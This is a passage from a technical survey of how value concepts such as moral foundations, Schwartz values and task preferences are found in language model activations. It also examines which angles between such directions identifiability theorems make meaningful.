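Another problem with *BACH-V* is that GPT-4o both wrote the seed sentences and scored every word, so the probes learned to predict what GPT-4o associates with each value. Its instructions also required every relevant sentence to contain the value's name. The example of an unrelated sentence for patriotism describes a breeze in a park, so the relevant and unrelated sentences differ in style and level of abstraction as well as in the value.

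Matched neutral texts would remove some of these differences. They would also capture whether a text is about a value at all, which ConVA's opposites don't. Both versions of the Ms. Carter text are about bullying and safety, so the difference between them mostly captures whether the text is for or against security. The difference between a text about patriotism and one about a breeze mostly captures whether patriotism is the subject. Two researchers could therefore each publish a "security vector" but measure different things. With a third version, in which Ms. Carter orders new chairs, a researcher could compute both directions and compare them.

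The probe should also not respond to unrelated concepts. Zhang and colleagues tested this well by running every probe on the texts for every value, which makes it unlikely that the probes detect only abstract moral talk. A stricter test would include concepts that aren't values, or repeat the training with shuffled labels to see how well a probe can do by chance.

Resampling tests whether the direction depends on particular training examples. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied which tasks models prefer. They trained a probe on tasks from five datasets, then retrained it five times, leaving out one dataset each time. The new directions had cosines between 0.705 and 0.959 with the original. The lowest cosine corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. That is a considerable change, but the two directions are still far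 closer than two random directions would be in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Finally, the researcher should test the probe on texts labelled by people, as Yu and colleagues did with Reddit posts. Agreement between GPT-4o and three other language models is weaker evidence, because all four may make the same errors. Accuracy on human labels can be low. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) tried to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. The first version of the paper reported 84.5% accuracy for a linear probe. The current version reports about 61% on held-out pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

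### From a value concept to a preference

In both ConVA and *BACH-V*, the labels describe what a text is about or which value it favours. Gilg and colleagues labelled tasks by the model's own choices, which brings their probe closer to something the model favours. They offered Gemma-3-27B two tasks at a time and let it choose which to complete. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary user requests, maths problems and harmful requests. From the choices, they estimated a utility μ for each task, such that

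P(choose A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ converts the difference into a probability using the bell curve. They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the model's activations when it read that task alone. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.867. When they left a whole topic out of the training, the correlation was still 0.834.

A probe could predict a model's choices by recognising task descriptions, without representing any preference. If the model likes maths, a probe that detects maths will predict its choices. To check for this, the researchers trained another probe on embeddings from a separate model that only encodes the text. The comparison depends on how strong that embedding model is. In an earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the text-only probe reached a correlation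 of 0.35 on new topics, against 0.82 for Gemma's activations. A reader objected that the embedding model was tiny. With a much larger one, the text-only probe came close to the 0.63 that a probe on Gemma's base model had reached. In the later paper, which uses the larger embedding model, Gemma's activations still did better.

Better evidence comes from changing the preference while keeping the task the same. Gilg and colleagues told the model that it adored or hated cheese, and the change in the probe's score for tasks about cheese correlated at about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices. A probe that only detected the topic of cheese would have given a cheese task roughly the same score each time. In another test, they changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography to add or reverse an interest, and the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons.

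Steering also worked, at least in Gemma. The researchers added the direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. From one extreme of steering strength to the other, the chance that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%, while a random direction had no effect. The earlier report had found a shift of only about 17 percentage points using a direction from layer 31. The later paper found that steering works best at layer 23 and prediction at layer 32. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted utilities even more accurately than in Gemma, at 0.943, but steering produced no comparable effect. The evidence for Qwen therefore shows that the direction carries information about preferences, but not that it influences them.

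It is less clear whose preferences these are. When the researchers gave Gemma the persona of a cruel man called Damien Kross, the probe switched to scoring harmful replies above benign ones. The text-only probe did not. Steering could still make Kross choose the benign task, which suggests that the direction represents more than obedience to the persona prompt. A direction that changes with the active character can still represent preference, but it is a poor candidate for a value that the model holds across characters. The direction also failed to carry over to a version of Qwen that Gilg and colleagues had further trained to be sadistic, where the correlation was −0.10.

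The utilities also don't show which value explains a choice. A model might prefer a maths problem to a request for a phishing email because it favours honesty or security, or because its developers trained it to refuse such requests, and any of these reasons would give the maths problem a higher utility. More than one direction can also fit the same preferences. Gilg and colleagues found several probes at right angles to one another that all track the model's preferences on familiar kinds of task, and they claim only that such a direction exists.

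## How value directions are arranged inside models

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) distinguishes three ways a model's directions for different values can be arranged. In collapse, all the directions point nearly the same way, so they show that a text is morally charged but not which value is at stake. In isolation, the directions are at right angles and share no component. In integration, they are distinct but related.

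Suppose that each value direction wᵢ is the sum of a part s that all the values have in common and a part dᵢ of its own:

wᵢ = s + dᵢ

If the separate parts are equally long, and at right angles to s and to one another, the cosine between any two directions is

cos θ = |s|² / (|s|² + |d|²)

The average cosine between value directions is close to 1 in collapse, 0 in isolation and in between in integration, so it measures how much the values have in common. It doesn't determine whether loyalty is nearer to authority than to care, because that depends on how the parts they don't share relate to one another. These comparisons assume that angles in activation space are meaningful, which is disputed.

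### What the moral foundations have in common

Reblitz-Richardson trained six linear probes, one for each of the five original moral foundations and one for liberty. The main model was OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2. For each foundation, the probe learned to tell 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the sentences in moral-neutral pairs matched for length, structure and topic. Every probe reached 100% accuracy at some layer, though on only a handful of held-out sentences.

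At layer 7, the average cosine between the six directions was 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees. In the simple model above, the common part would account for about a quarter of each direction's squared length. The average was similar in the other layers where resampling the sentences gave stable directions. It was also similar in OLMoE-1B-7B, a model that sends each token through a few of 64 specialised subnetworks in each layer.

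Directions for any six concepts might share a component merely because the researcher contrasts each concept with neutral text. To check this, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral directions in the same way, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013. When these concepts were instead all contrasted with one common set of 40 neutral statements, the average rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure, because subtracting the same neutral average from every concept puts the same component into every direction.

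These results are good evidence against both collapse and isolation in this model, but weaker evidence that the common part is about morality. Moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson concedes that the experiment does not separate morality from emotion. The choice of comparison concepts is also a problem, because tense and topic are not part of one family the way care, fairness and loyalty are. Six emotions or six sports might share as much as the six foundations do.

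Ai2 has also published 37 snapshots of OLMo-2 1B from the first 36,000 steps of its training, which show when the common part appeared. At the start, the average cosine was 0.06 and the probes did no better than chance. The cosine and accuracy rose to 0.31 and 87% after 2,000 steps, and to 0.34 and 97% by step 5,000. The cosine then drifted down to 0.29 while accuracy barely changed. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the geometry settles well before accuracy does, but in these figures most of the increase in both came by step 5,000. The later decline in the cosine suggests that the foundations became slightly more distinct after the probes could already detect them. In an earlier run that did not fix the probes' random seed, the cosine jumped suddenly between about 0.28 and 0.38, but these jumps disappeared once the seed was fixed.

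### Do the foundations form two groups?

In its stricter form, Reblitz-Richardson's definition of integration also requires the angles to reflect relationships known from moral psychology. The most obvious such relationship is the division into individualizing foundations (care, fairness and liberty) and binding ones (loyalty, authority and sanctity). If the angles reflected this division, cosines should be higher within the groups than between them. At layer 7, the published cosines average 0.265 within the groups and 0.260 between them.

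Some pairs of directions are closer than others, but their closeness does not follow the theory's grouping. Loyalty and authority have the highest cosine, at 0.33, and liberty is almost as close to both. Fairness is closer to loyalty and authority (0.29 each) than to care (0.26). An algorithm that merges the closest directions step by step did not recover the theory's two groups at any layer. It most consistently paired care with sanctity, putting them in the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers, although the theory puts them in different groups. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both concern protecting something vulnerable.

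The formal test of the two groups is too weak to be conclusive. It compares the theory's division with the only nine other ways of splitting six foundations into two groups of three. Even if the theory's division fitted best, the p-value would be 1/10, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. The actual p-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, and the theory's division never ranked above fourth. There could still be a small tendency towards the two groups, but a split strong enough to organise the whole set would probably have shown up in the averages.

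Yu and colleagues looked for the same division in 14 models, the base and instruction-trained versions of seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 70 billion parameters. For each pair of foundations, they computed a direction from scenarios about one to scenarios about the other. They then measured how far apart Reddit posts that people had labelled with the two foundations lay along this direction, relative to the spread of the posts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, the distance was 0.82 between sanctity and authority but only 0.07 between loyalty and authority.

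Sanctity stood apart from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12, and loyalty and authority nearly merged in all 14. This arrangement is closer to how Landy and Bartels' participants grouped moral violations than to the theory's two groups, which did not appear here either.

Both studies find that the division is missing and identify the same closest pair, but they differ on how close that pair is. The distance of 0.07 in one study looks like collapse, while the cosine of 0.33 in the other is an angle of about 71 degrees. Their results also seem to differ on sanctity. The studies' designs differ in several ways that could explain this.

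| | Reblitz-Richardson | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | small base models from one developer | base and instruction-trained models from three families |
| Texts used to find directions | 32 matched pairs per foundation | about 200 scenarios per foundation |
| Method | linear probes | difference-in-means vectors |
| Measure of closeness | angle between directions | separation of labelled Reddit posts |
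| Loyalty and authority | closest pair at layer 7, but clearly distinct | nearly merged |
| Sanctity | often paired with care | usually isolated |

The measure of closeness probably matters most. In Yu and colleagues' study, a short distance may mean that a model hardly distinguishes loyalty from authority, or that a contrast learned from short scenarios works badly on Reddit posts. Their simpler test of whether a foundation's direction detects that foundation at all favours the second explanation. They report the AUC, the probability that a post with the label scores higher than a comparison post. In the base models, the median AUC was 0.61 for authority and 0.56 for loyalty, where guessing would give 0.5. If a direction can barely detect loyalty in these posts, its failure to tell loyalty from authority is weak evidence that the model itself hardly distinguishes them.

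The extraction method also changes the angles. When Reblitz-Richardson replaced the probes with mean differences, the average cosine rose from 0.22 to 0.41. A researcher could therefore report that the foundations are much closer together while using the same model and texts.

Instruction training is a less convincing explanation, because loyalty and authority nearly merge even in the base models, which never had it. Yu and colleagues suggest that models learn to treat fairness, loyalty and authority as one kind of compliance because developers reward them for being unbiased, helpful and obedient. That might explain why the three lie especially close together in some instruction-trained models.

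The results on sanctity may not actually conflict. In an earlier version of their paper, which covered two models, Yu and colleagues found that sanctity was far from every other foundation but closest to care. An algorithm that has to merge sanctity with another foundation could therefore easily merge it with care.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether a contrast between two foundations carries over to Schwartz's values. They steered each model from authority towards care and gave it a Schwartz questionnaire. The theories predict that universalism and benevolence should rise while tradition and conformity fall. Counting the two broader groups these values belong to, 64 of 84 changes went in the predicted direction. The changes are not independent, though, because the scores for the broader groups are partly averages of the others. Results also varied greatly between models. Three Qwen base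 models and the instruction-trained Mistral matched every prediction, including one about political ideology, while the base Mistral matched none.

### The circle of Schwartz values

Schwartz's circle is a more detailed prediction than a split into two groups. Han and colleagues found this circle inside Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only in part of what they extracted.

For each value, one study computed two difference-in-means vectors from the model's answers to real users' queries, drawn from a set of 26,334. For the intrinsic vector, the model answered without a system prompt, so the values it expressed came from training. For the prompted vector, a system prompt told the model to hold the value, for example by describing it as someone who values excitement and novelty.

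The two vectors pointed in related directions at every layer. To find out what each had of its own, Han and colleagues subtracted the part that lay along the other:

v_own = v_intrinsic − [(v_intrinsic · v_prompted) / |v_prompted|²] v_prompted

They repeated this with the roles reversed and steered the model with all four vectors. The table shows the average change across the ten values on a questionnaire with a six-point scale.

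| Vector added | In English | Average over five languages |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.86 | +1.74 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +2.21 |
| Intrinsic, without the part along the prompted vector | +0.23 | +0.47 |
| Prompted, without the part along the intrinsic vector | +1.31 | +1.62 |

The intrinsic vector loses most of its effect without the shared part, while the prompted vector keeps more than half. The prompted vector therefore contains something that makes the model express a value but plays little part when the model does so unprompted. Much of it isn't specific to any one value. When Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one for each value, the ten differences had an average cosine of 0.476 with one another. They interpret this common direction as a general tendency to follow instructions. Adding it made the model better at following instructions about grammatical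 gender in translations, which supports their interpretation. It did not help the model format output as JSON, which the model had trouble with anyway.

The part unique to each vector also affected wording. Steering with the part unique to the prompted vector made answers much more repetitive. For achievement, its frequent words included "achieve", "excellence" and "goal", while the part unique to the intrinsic vector tended to produce ordinary words such as "provide" and "consider". A researcher who extracts a "security vector" from prompted answers will therefore also capture some obedience and some tendency to repeat the word "security". The intrinsic vector is better for measuring which values a model expresses unprompted.

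The vectors came from English answers, but they also worked on translated questionnaires. The intrinsic vector raised scores by 1.37 points in Chinese and 1.29 in Korean, and by more in Spanish (2.13) and French (2.05) than in English. The vectors therefore probably don't just promote English keywords. The result is weaker evidence that they capture the value concepts themselves, since the translated questionnaires contain the same questions. Han and colleagues also chose the layer and strength of steering by how well they worked on this questionnaire. However, the vectors also shifted answers to separate dilemmas, though moderately less in other languages.

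To look for the circle, Han and colleagues took the axis that each value's intrinsic and prompted vectors had most in common. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the few dimensions along which a set of points varies most. Two dimensions explained 72.5% of the variance among the ten shared axes. For ten directions at right angles to each other, two dimensions would explain only 2/9, or about 22%. In the plane of those two dimensions, the values clustered roughly as Schwartz's theory predicts. The axes that distinguished intrinsic from prompted expression showed no such circle, so the method does not produce one from every set of directions.

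The match with the theory was closest for its four broad groups of values. After shifting, rotating and scaling the points to fit the theoretical circle, Han and colleagues obtained an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, meaning that the theory accounted for that share of the variation in position. An R² this high is easier to reach than it may seem, because four points in a plane have only eight coordinates and the fitting can adjust for four of them. The ten separate values would be a proper test of the theory, but for these they claim only that the match was better than for random arrangements.

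The labels alone could also have produced a circle. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers separately for each value, so the same answer could count as expressing both benevolence and universalism. An answer that recommends volunteering at a refugee shelter would probably count as both. If neighbouring values often occur in the same answers, their average activations will be similar even if the model represents the values separately.

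A small calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose ten values contribute ten components u₁ to u₁₀ of equal length, all at right angles, so the model itself has no circle. Suppose also that 73% of the answers that express a value also express a given neighbour, compared with 33% of the other answers, while values further apart occur independently. The difference between the averages for value k then includes 0.73 − 0.33 = 0.4 of each neighbour:

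vₖ = uₖ + 0.4uₖ₋₁ + 0.4uₖ₊₁

Principal component analysis places these ten vectors in a perfect circle in Schwartz's order, and the first two components explain about 54% of the variance, so isolated directions would look integrated in this analysis. If overlap extended to values two places apart, that share could be even higher.

The circle in Qwen may still be real, and how often the labels overlapped would have to be measured. A regression that includes every label, and so estimates all ten contributions at once, could test whether the circle is an artefact. In the calculation above, this regression would recover the separate components and the circle would vanish. If the circle survived in Qwen, the case for a circular structure in the model's activations would be much stronger. If it vanished, the circle would instead reflect which values occur together in the model's answers, or which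 ones GPT-4o-mini tends to confuse.

### When values conflict

Each direction discussed so far represents one value. But values often matter because they conflict, as loyalty and honesty did for the sister in the warehouse. A model might represent such a conflict by combining two value directions or in some other way.

To test this, Reblitz-Richardson collected 300 short dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 possible pairs of foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more agony, which sets care against authority. A probe learned to tell the dilemmas for each pair from matched neutral texts. The next step was to measure how much of the probe's direction lay in the plane of the two foundations involved. If w is the dilemma direction, scaled to length 1, and p is its projection onto that plane, the score is

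S = |p|²

A score of 1 would mean that the dilemma direction is entirely a mixture of the two foundation directions. The average score was 0.118 at the best layer for each pair. Pairs of foundations that were not in the dilemma scored 0.044, so the dilemma's own foundations explained about 2.7 times as much. Averaging over all layers instead of picking the best gave 0.091 for the dilemma's own foundations and 0.039 for the others. The two foundations usually contributed about equally, and dilemmas that shared a foundation had more similar directions than those that didn't.

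The directions for dilemmas are therefore related to those for single foundations, but about 88% of their squared length lies in other directions. Reblitz-Richardson takes this remainder to be specific to the conflict and concludes that the model "represents moral tension itself". That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, because each probe learned 2,048 weights from about 16 dilemmas and their neutral twins, so much of its direction may be noise. Some of the rest may reflect the settings of the stories. A direction for texts in which both foundations matter but agree would be a useful comparison. If its remainder were just as large, conflict could not be the explanation.

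Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, studied conflicts in the model's own answers, so their work is closer to expressed values. They wrote requests that set two of ten values against each other. In one, a user wants to remove a wasp nest without professional help, so helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness. They usually stated in the system prompt which value should come first, and they tested both orders. Another model, Kimi K2.6, then scored how well each answer preserved each of the two values. Che and Wu tried to predict the difference between the two scores, which could range from −100 to 100.

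A separate probe for every pair of values would need labelled answers for every pair. Che and Wu instead give each value i a loading λᵢ, and build the direction for a conflict between values i and j from the difference between their loadings:

ŵᵢⱼ = Aᵀ(λᵢ − λⱼ)

Here A contains one or more axes in activation space that all the conflicts share. They first fit a direction for each labeled pair and find the axes that best capture these directions. They then choose loadings whose differences match the fitted directions as closely as possible. They exclude the pair they want to predict from both steps.

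With a single axis, each loading is a number. Suppose the fitted direction for honesty against helpfulness has a component of 0.5 along the axis, and the one for privacy against helpfulness has 0.4. Che and Wu require the loadings to sum to zero, so they are 0.2 for honesty, 0.1 for privacy and −0.3 for helpfulness. The direction for honesty against privacy then has a component of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, although nobody has labelled a conflict between those two values.

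Che and Wu tested this on five instruction-trained models: three from the Qwen family, Mistral-7B and Phi-4. The average AUC on pairs not used in fitting was between 0.69 and 0.81. They calculated it separately for each priority order, so a readout could not score well merely by detecting which value the system prompt favoured. They also excluded pairs whose outcome was almost entirely predictable from that order, so each model's average covers 9 to 12 pairs and the averages are not strictly comparable.

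The method worked best when one of the two values was helpfulness or autonomy, where it came close to probes trained on the pair itself. It was weaker for conflicts between protective values such as honesty, privacy and fairness, because the formula then relies on small differences. In the example, the prediction for honesty against privacy depends on the gap between 0.5 and 0.4, and a modest error in either number could reverse its sign. Che and Wu saw such reversals when they tried to extend the loadings from ten pairs to new ones. The method put honesty and fairness on the wrong side of privacy, which only one pair had connected to the other values.

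The success of one axis is also weaker evidence about how values are arranged than it may seem. Multiplying a readout by a positive number doesn't change how it ranks answers, and AUROC depends only on the ranking. With one axis, the readouts for honesty against helpfulness and privacy against helpfulness therefore rank answers identically. For a new pair, the loadings determine only which end of the axis belongs to which value. A single axis can order ten values along a line, but it can't represent Schwartz's circle or distinguish two values that compete with helpfulness for different reasons.

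Adding a second axis improved predictions very little. This might mean that the models resolve conflicts mostly along one dimension, but that is hard to judge because nine of the ten pairs tested involved helpfulness or autonomy, so one contrast was bound to dominate. That contrast might simply be between complying and refusing, but most of the predictive power remained when Che and Wu removed a refusal direction in Qwen2.5-7B.

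The axis also differs from the common moral component that Reblitz-Richardson found. If two value directions are s + dᵢ and s + dⱼ, where s is the common component, their difference is dᵢ − dⱼ, and s cancels out. A model could therefore have both a component that all its values share and a separate axis along which it resolves many conflicts between them.

Che and Wu also had some success predicting and changing outcomes in Qwen. When they used labels for the target pair to set the scale, the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, predicted which value would win with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.88. A classifier that saw only the words reached 0.68 to 0.70. For steering, they again used directions built without the target pair's labels. On eight pairs in Qwen2.5-7B, switching from one end of the direction to the other moved the outcome by 42.8 points on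 average, compared with 59.0 for directions fitted to the pair itself and 3.2 for random directions. They tested only one random direction per pair, and some of these had large effects, so the results for single pairs are less reliable than the average.

### Where personas separate

A value direction can also differ from the region that a whole outlook occupies. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) compared activations for personas with different ethical and political views. Across several models, the activations differed strongly between personas only in the last third of the layers. Some ethical outlooks overlapped there, including moral nihilism and utilitarianism, while conservatism and liberalism occupied more distinct regions.

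Activations for nihilism and utilitarianism can overlap even when the directions for the two views are clearly different, as with the loyalty and fairness stories in the earlier toy table, so the overlap doesn't show that the models barely distinguish them. Political statements may also differ from one another in subject matter more than ethical statements do, which would separate their activations regardless of what the model represents about the people who hold those views.

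## What a model's outputs leave undetermined about its representations

The angles and clusters described so far come from particular networks. A second network might respond identically to every prompt but have different angles between its representations. Whether this can happen depends on how much a model's outputs determine about its activations, which a theorem mostly settles for the last layer.

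### Identifiability up to a transformation

In the classical sense, a statistical model is identifiable if no two settings of its parameters produce the same probability distribution. With θ for the parameters and p_θ for the distribution, the condition is

p_θ = p_θ′ implies θ = θ′

Neural networks fail this condition for trivial reasons. If two neurons in a layer trade places and take their connections with them, the parameters change but the outputs don't. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, therefore use a weaker condition:

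p_θ = p_θ′ implies θ ~ θ′

Here θ ~ θ′ means that an allowed transformation turns one model's representations into the other's. The condition is more informative when we allow fewer transformations. If we allowed all of them, every network would count as identifiable.

Their theorem concerns the last step of a language model, which turns the final activation into probabilities. Let f(x) be the final activation for a text x, and let g(y) be the fixed list of numbers that the model stores for token y. Both lists have M entries. Then

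p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. Suppose two models have the same vocabulary and the same M, and give every token the same probability after every text. If they also meet a condition called diversity, there is an invertible matrix A such that

f′(x) = A f(x) for every text x

The second model's activations may be a rotated, stretched or sheared version of the first's, but they can't be a bent version. The differences between token vectors change by the inverse transpose of A, which exactly compensates:

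(A⁻ᵀg) · (Af) = g · f

Diversity requires the differences between token vectors to point in M independent directions, so the vocabulary needs at least M + 1 tokens. This requirement is easy to meet. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. Later versions of the theorem also require the final activations to span all M dimensions.

The proof compares the probabilities of two tokens, a and b. In their ratio the denominators cancel, which leaves

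log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x)

The two models agree on the left side, so they must agree on the right. Each pair of tokens therefore gives one linear equation connecting f′(x) with f(x). Take M pairs with independent differences, and make these differences the columns of a matrix, L for the first model and L′ for the second. Then

L′ᵀ f′(x) = Lᵀ f(x), so f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ f(x)

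The matrix in front of f(x) contains only token vectors, so it is the same for every text.

The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers, where researchers found most of the value directions described above. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) calls identifiability in those layers an open problem. The outputs probably determine even less about them, because later layers can undo a change made in an earlier one.

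### What all equivalent models share

The theorem also assumes that the two models have the same number of dimensions. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) drops both this assumption and the diversity assumption. Suppose a model's activations fill three dimensions, but the differences between its token vectors all lie in a plane. The part of an activation perpendicular to that plane never affects a probability, so another model could change that part in any way, or omit it, and have the same outputs. *All or None* proves that two models have the same outputs exactly when their representations, without the parts that don't affect the outputs, are equal up to an invertible linear transformation.

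Some linear properties therefore hold either in all models with the same outputs or in none of them. One such property concerns linear probing. Suppose we append the question "Does this passage show loyalty?" to a story and record how the model divides its probability between "yes" and "no". The property holds if a linear probe can recover this division from the activation for the story alone. If one model has this property, so does every model with the same outputs, provided the probe uses only the parts of the activations that affect the outputs. A model's outputs can thus determine whether a value concept is linearly readable from its activations.

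In many models, the difference between the token vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is roughly parallel to the difference for "lucky" and "luckiest". Equivalent models must share this parallelism only within the part of the space that affects the outputs. Plots of whole representations often show it too, though the theory doesn't guarantee this. Marconato and colleagues suggest that this may be because the diversity condition holds in practice, or because training favours some of the equivalent models over others. They also point out that the differences between random strings could be parallel, so a linear pattern need not have a meaning that people would recognise.

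These results require exactly equal outputs, which no two separately trained models have. Even unlimited data would not guarantee equality, because a softmax gives every string some probability and so cannot exactly match real text, where some strings never occur. The models must also have the same vocabulary, which rules out directly comparing Llama and Qwen, for example.

### What this means for angles between values

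Suppose a model's final activations have two entries, the first for loyalty and the second for fairness. A second model has the same outputs, but its activations are the first model's multiplied by the matrix A with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). A story with activation (a, b) in the first model therefore has activation (a + b, b) in the second.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Activation for a story | (a, b) | (a + b, b) |
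| Mean difference for loyalty | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Mean difference for fairness | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Cosine between the mean differences | 0 | 0.71 |
| Probe for loyalty | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Probe for fairness | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Cosine between the probes | 0 | −0.71 |
| Loyalty score | a | a |
| Fairness score | b | b |

The mean differences transform by A, as the activations do. The probes must transform by the inverse transpose of A to keep every story's score the same. In the second model, the loyalty probe's score is (a + b) − b = a, as before.

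The two models give every reply the same probability, so they express the same values in every conversation. Any linear separation possible in one model's activations is also possible in the other's, but the angles between the directions for loyalty and fairness differ. Someone who reads these angles as relationships between values would conclude that loyalty and fairness are unrelated in the first model. For the second model, the same person would conclude that the two values are close if they used mean differences, or opposed if they used probes.

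The example gives another reason not to steer with a probe's weights. In the first model, adding (1, 0) raises the loyalty score by 1 and doesn't change fairness. In the second, adding the matching probe, (1, −1), raises loyalty by 2 and lowers fairness by 1. Adding the mean difference for loyalty has the same effect in both models. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* argues that many such confusions arise because probes and steering vectors are stored as lists of the same length, so researchers treat them as the same kind of object. This may also be part of why the moral foundations looked closer together when Reblitz-Richardson replaced probes with mean differences.

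If ten value directions are linearly independent, one invertible matrix will make them all perpendicular, and another will place them as close as we like to a perfect circle in Schwartz's order. Every invertible matrix preserves some features, including the number of dimensions that the directions span. If the ten directions lay exactly in a plane, every invertible matrix would also preserve their order around it, apart from a possible reversal. The ten axes that Han and colleagues found in Qwen are only partly confined to a plane.

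### Choosing a measure of angle

A researcher who has a model's weights can measure its activations directly instead of inferring them from its outputs, and the angles between those activations are facts about that network. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* accepts this, but adds that attributing the angles to more than one training run requires showing that they recur across runs.

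Even within a single network, we have to decide which measure of angle is meaningful. If one entry of the activations varies a hundred times as much as the others, it can dominate the ordinary cosine even if it has nothing to do with values. Inside an attention head, the network's outputs don't determine the ordinary angles between queries. A head compares queries with keys by taking their dot products. In standard attention, we could multiply all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose without changing any output, but the angles between queries could change. The residual stream would stay the same, so this problem doesn't affect value directions that researchers read there.

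Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose a measure based on meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely whatever the other does. For example, a text can switch from English to French whether it is about a king or a queen. Their causal inner product is a way of multiplying two vectors that gives zero for any two causally separable concepts. In practice, they estimate it from the covariance matrix Σ of the token vectors:

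⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

This is the same as whitening the space (stretching it until the token vectors vary equally in every direction) and then measuring ordinary angles.

The proposal solves much of the problem. If we change the coordinates, Σ changes along with the vectors, so the cosine is the same in equivalent models. An inner product also converts probes into steering vectors. In the second model above, the inner product that makes the two mean differences perpendicular converts the loyalty probe (1, −1) into (1, 0) and the fairness probe (0, 1) into (1, 1), which are the mean differences.

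But the model's outputs give us no reason to prefer this inner product to any other. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the output distribution is the same whichever invertible matrix we use to change the coordinates. The case for the causal inner product therefore rests on the idea that separable concepts ought to be perpendicular, which is hard to apply to values. A writer can combine stimulation with security, or loyalty with unfairness, in any proportion. If that makes them separable, all ten Schwartz values are perpendicular by definition, and we could not discover a circular arrangement among them. If it doesn't, because pursuing one value tends to get in the way of another, we need to know how the values are related before we can choose the inner product we meant to use to find that out.

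The covariance estimate avoids this circularity, since it doesn't require a list of separable concepts, but it has a different weakness. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that the perpendicular directions in this line of work are trivial in spaces with many dimensions. After whitening, even random token vectors from an untrained model show the same geometry as trained ones. This is unsurprising, since in 3,584 dimensions the cosine between two random directions usually lies within about 0.03 of zero.

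We could therefore infer very little from a near-zero cosine between loyalty and fairness, while a cosine of 0.3 would be hard to explain as chance. The average of 0.26 that Reblitz-Richardson found is also hard to explain as chance, but it is an ordinary cosine from layer 7, and the token vectors belong to the last layer. A researcher could repeat the measurement with the covariance of the layer-7 activations in place of Σ. The result would not depend on the coordinates, but it would depend on the texts used to compute the covariance, and legal documents might give different angles from novels.

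### Models that almost agree

Real models never have identical outputs, so the theorem is useful in practice only if similar outputs imply similar representations. The usual measure of how far apart two models' outputs are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average over texts x of Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)]

KL divergence is a natural measure of how close two language models are, because their standard training objective amounts to minimising KL divergence from the distribution of the data. But Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence while no linear transformation even approximately maps one model's final activations onto the other's.

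In one construction, a model's final activations form clusters, one for each most likely token. A second model rearranges the clusters and moves the token vectors along with them. Each text keeps the same most likely token, but the order of the less likely ones changes. As the token vectors get longer, the less likely tokens lose nearly all their probability, so the rearrangement hardly affects the KL divergence between the two models. Increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average correlation between the two sets of activations, after the best linear matching, never rose above about 0.001.

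This can happen because KL divergence gives little weight to improbable tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, that token's term in the sum is only about 0.000007, although the log-probabilities differ by 6.9. The final activations have to account for that difference, since it is a difference between dot products.

Nielsen and colleagues saw similar rearrangements in small image classifiers trained twice on the same pictures. The truck cluster lay between cars and ships in one model and between cars and horses in the other. The two models had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their outputs were not close. The example shows that equally good models can have different representations, which is less surprising than the theorem.

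In a follow-up paper, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, show that closeness does carry over if we measure it by logits. A logit is the score f(x) · g(y) that a model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. After centring each model's logits on zero, the squared logit distance is the average over texts of

Σ (logit in the first model − logit in the second)²

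The improbable token in the example would add about 48 to this sum. If the logit distance is small enough, the two models' final activations are close to linear transformations of each other. If a linear readout recovers a concept from one model, some linear readout also recovers it from the other, with an error at most proportional to the squared logit distance.

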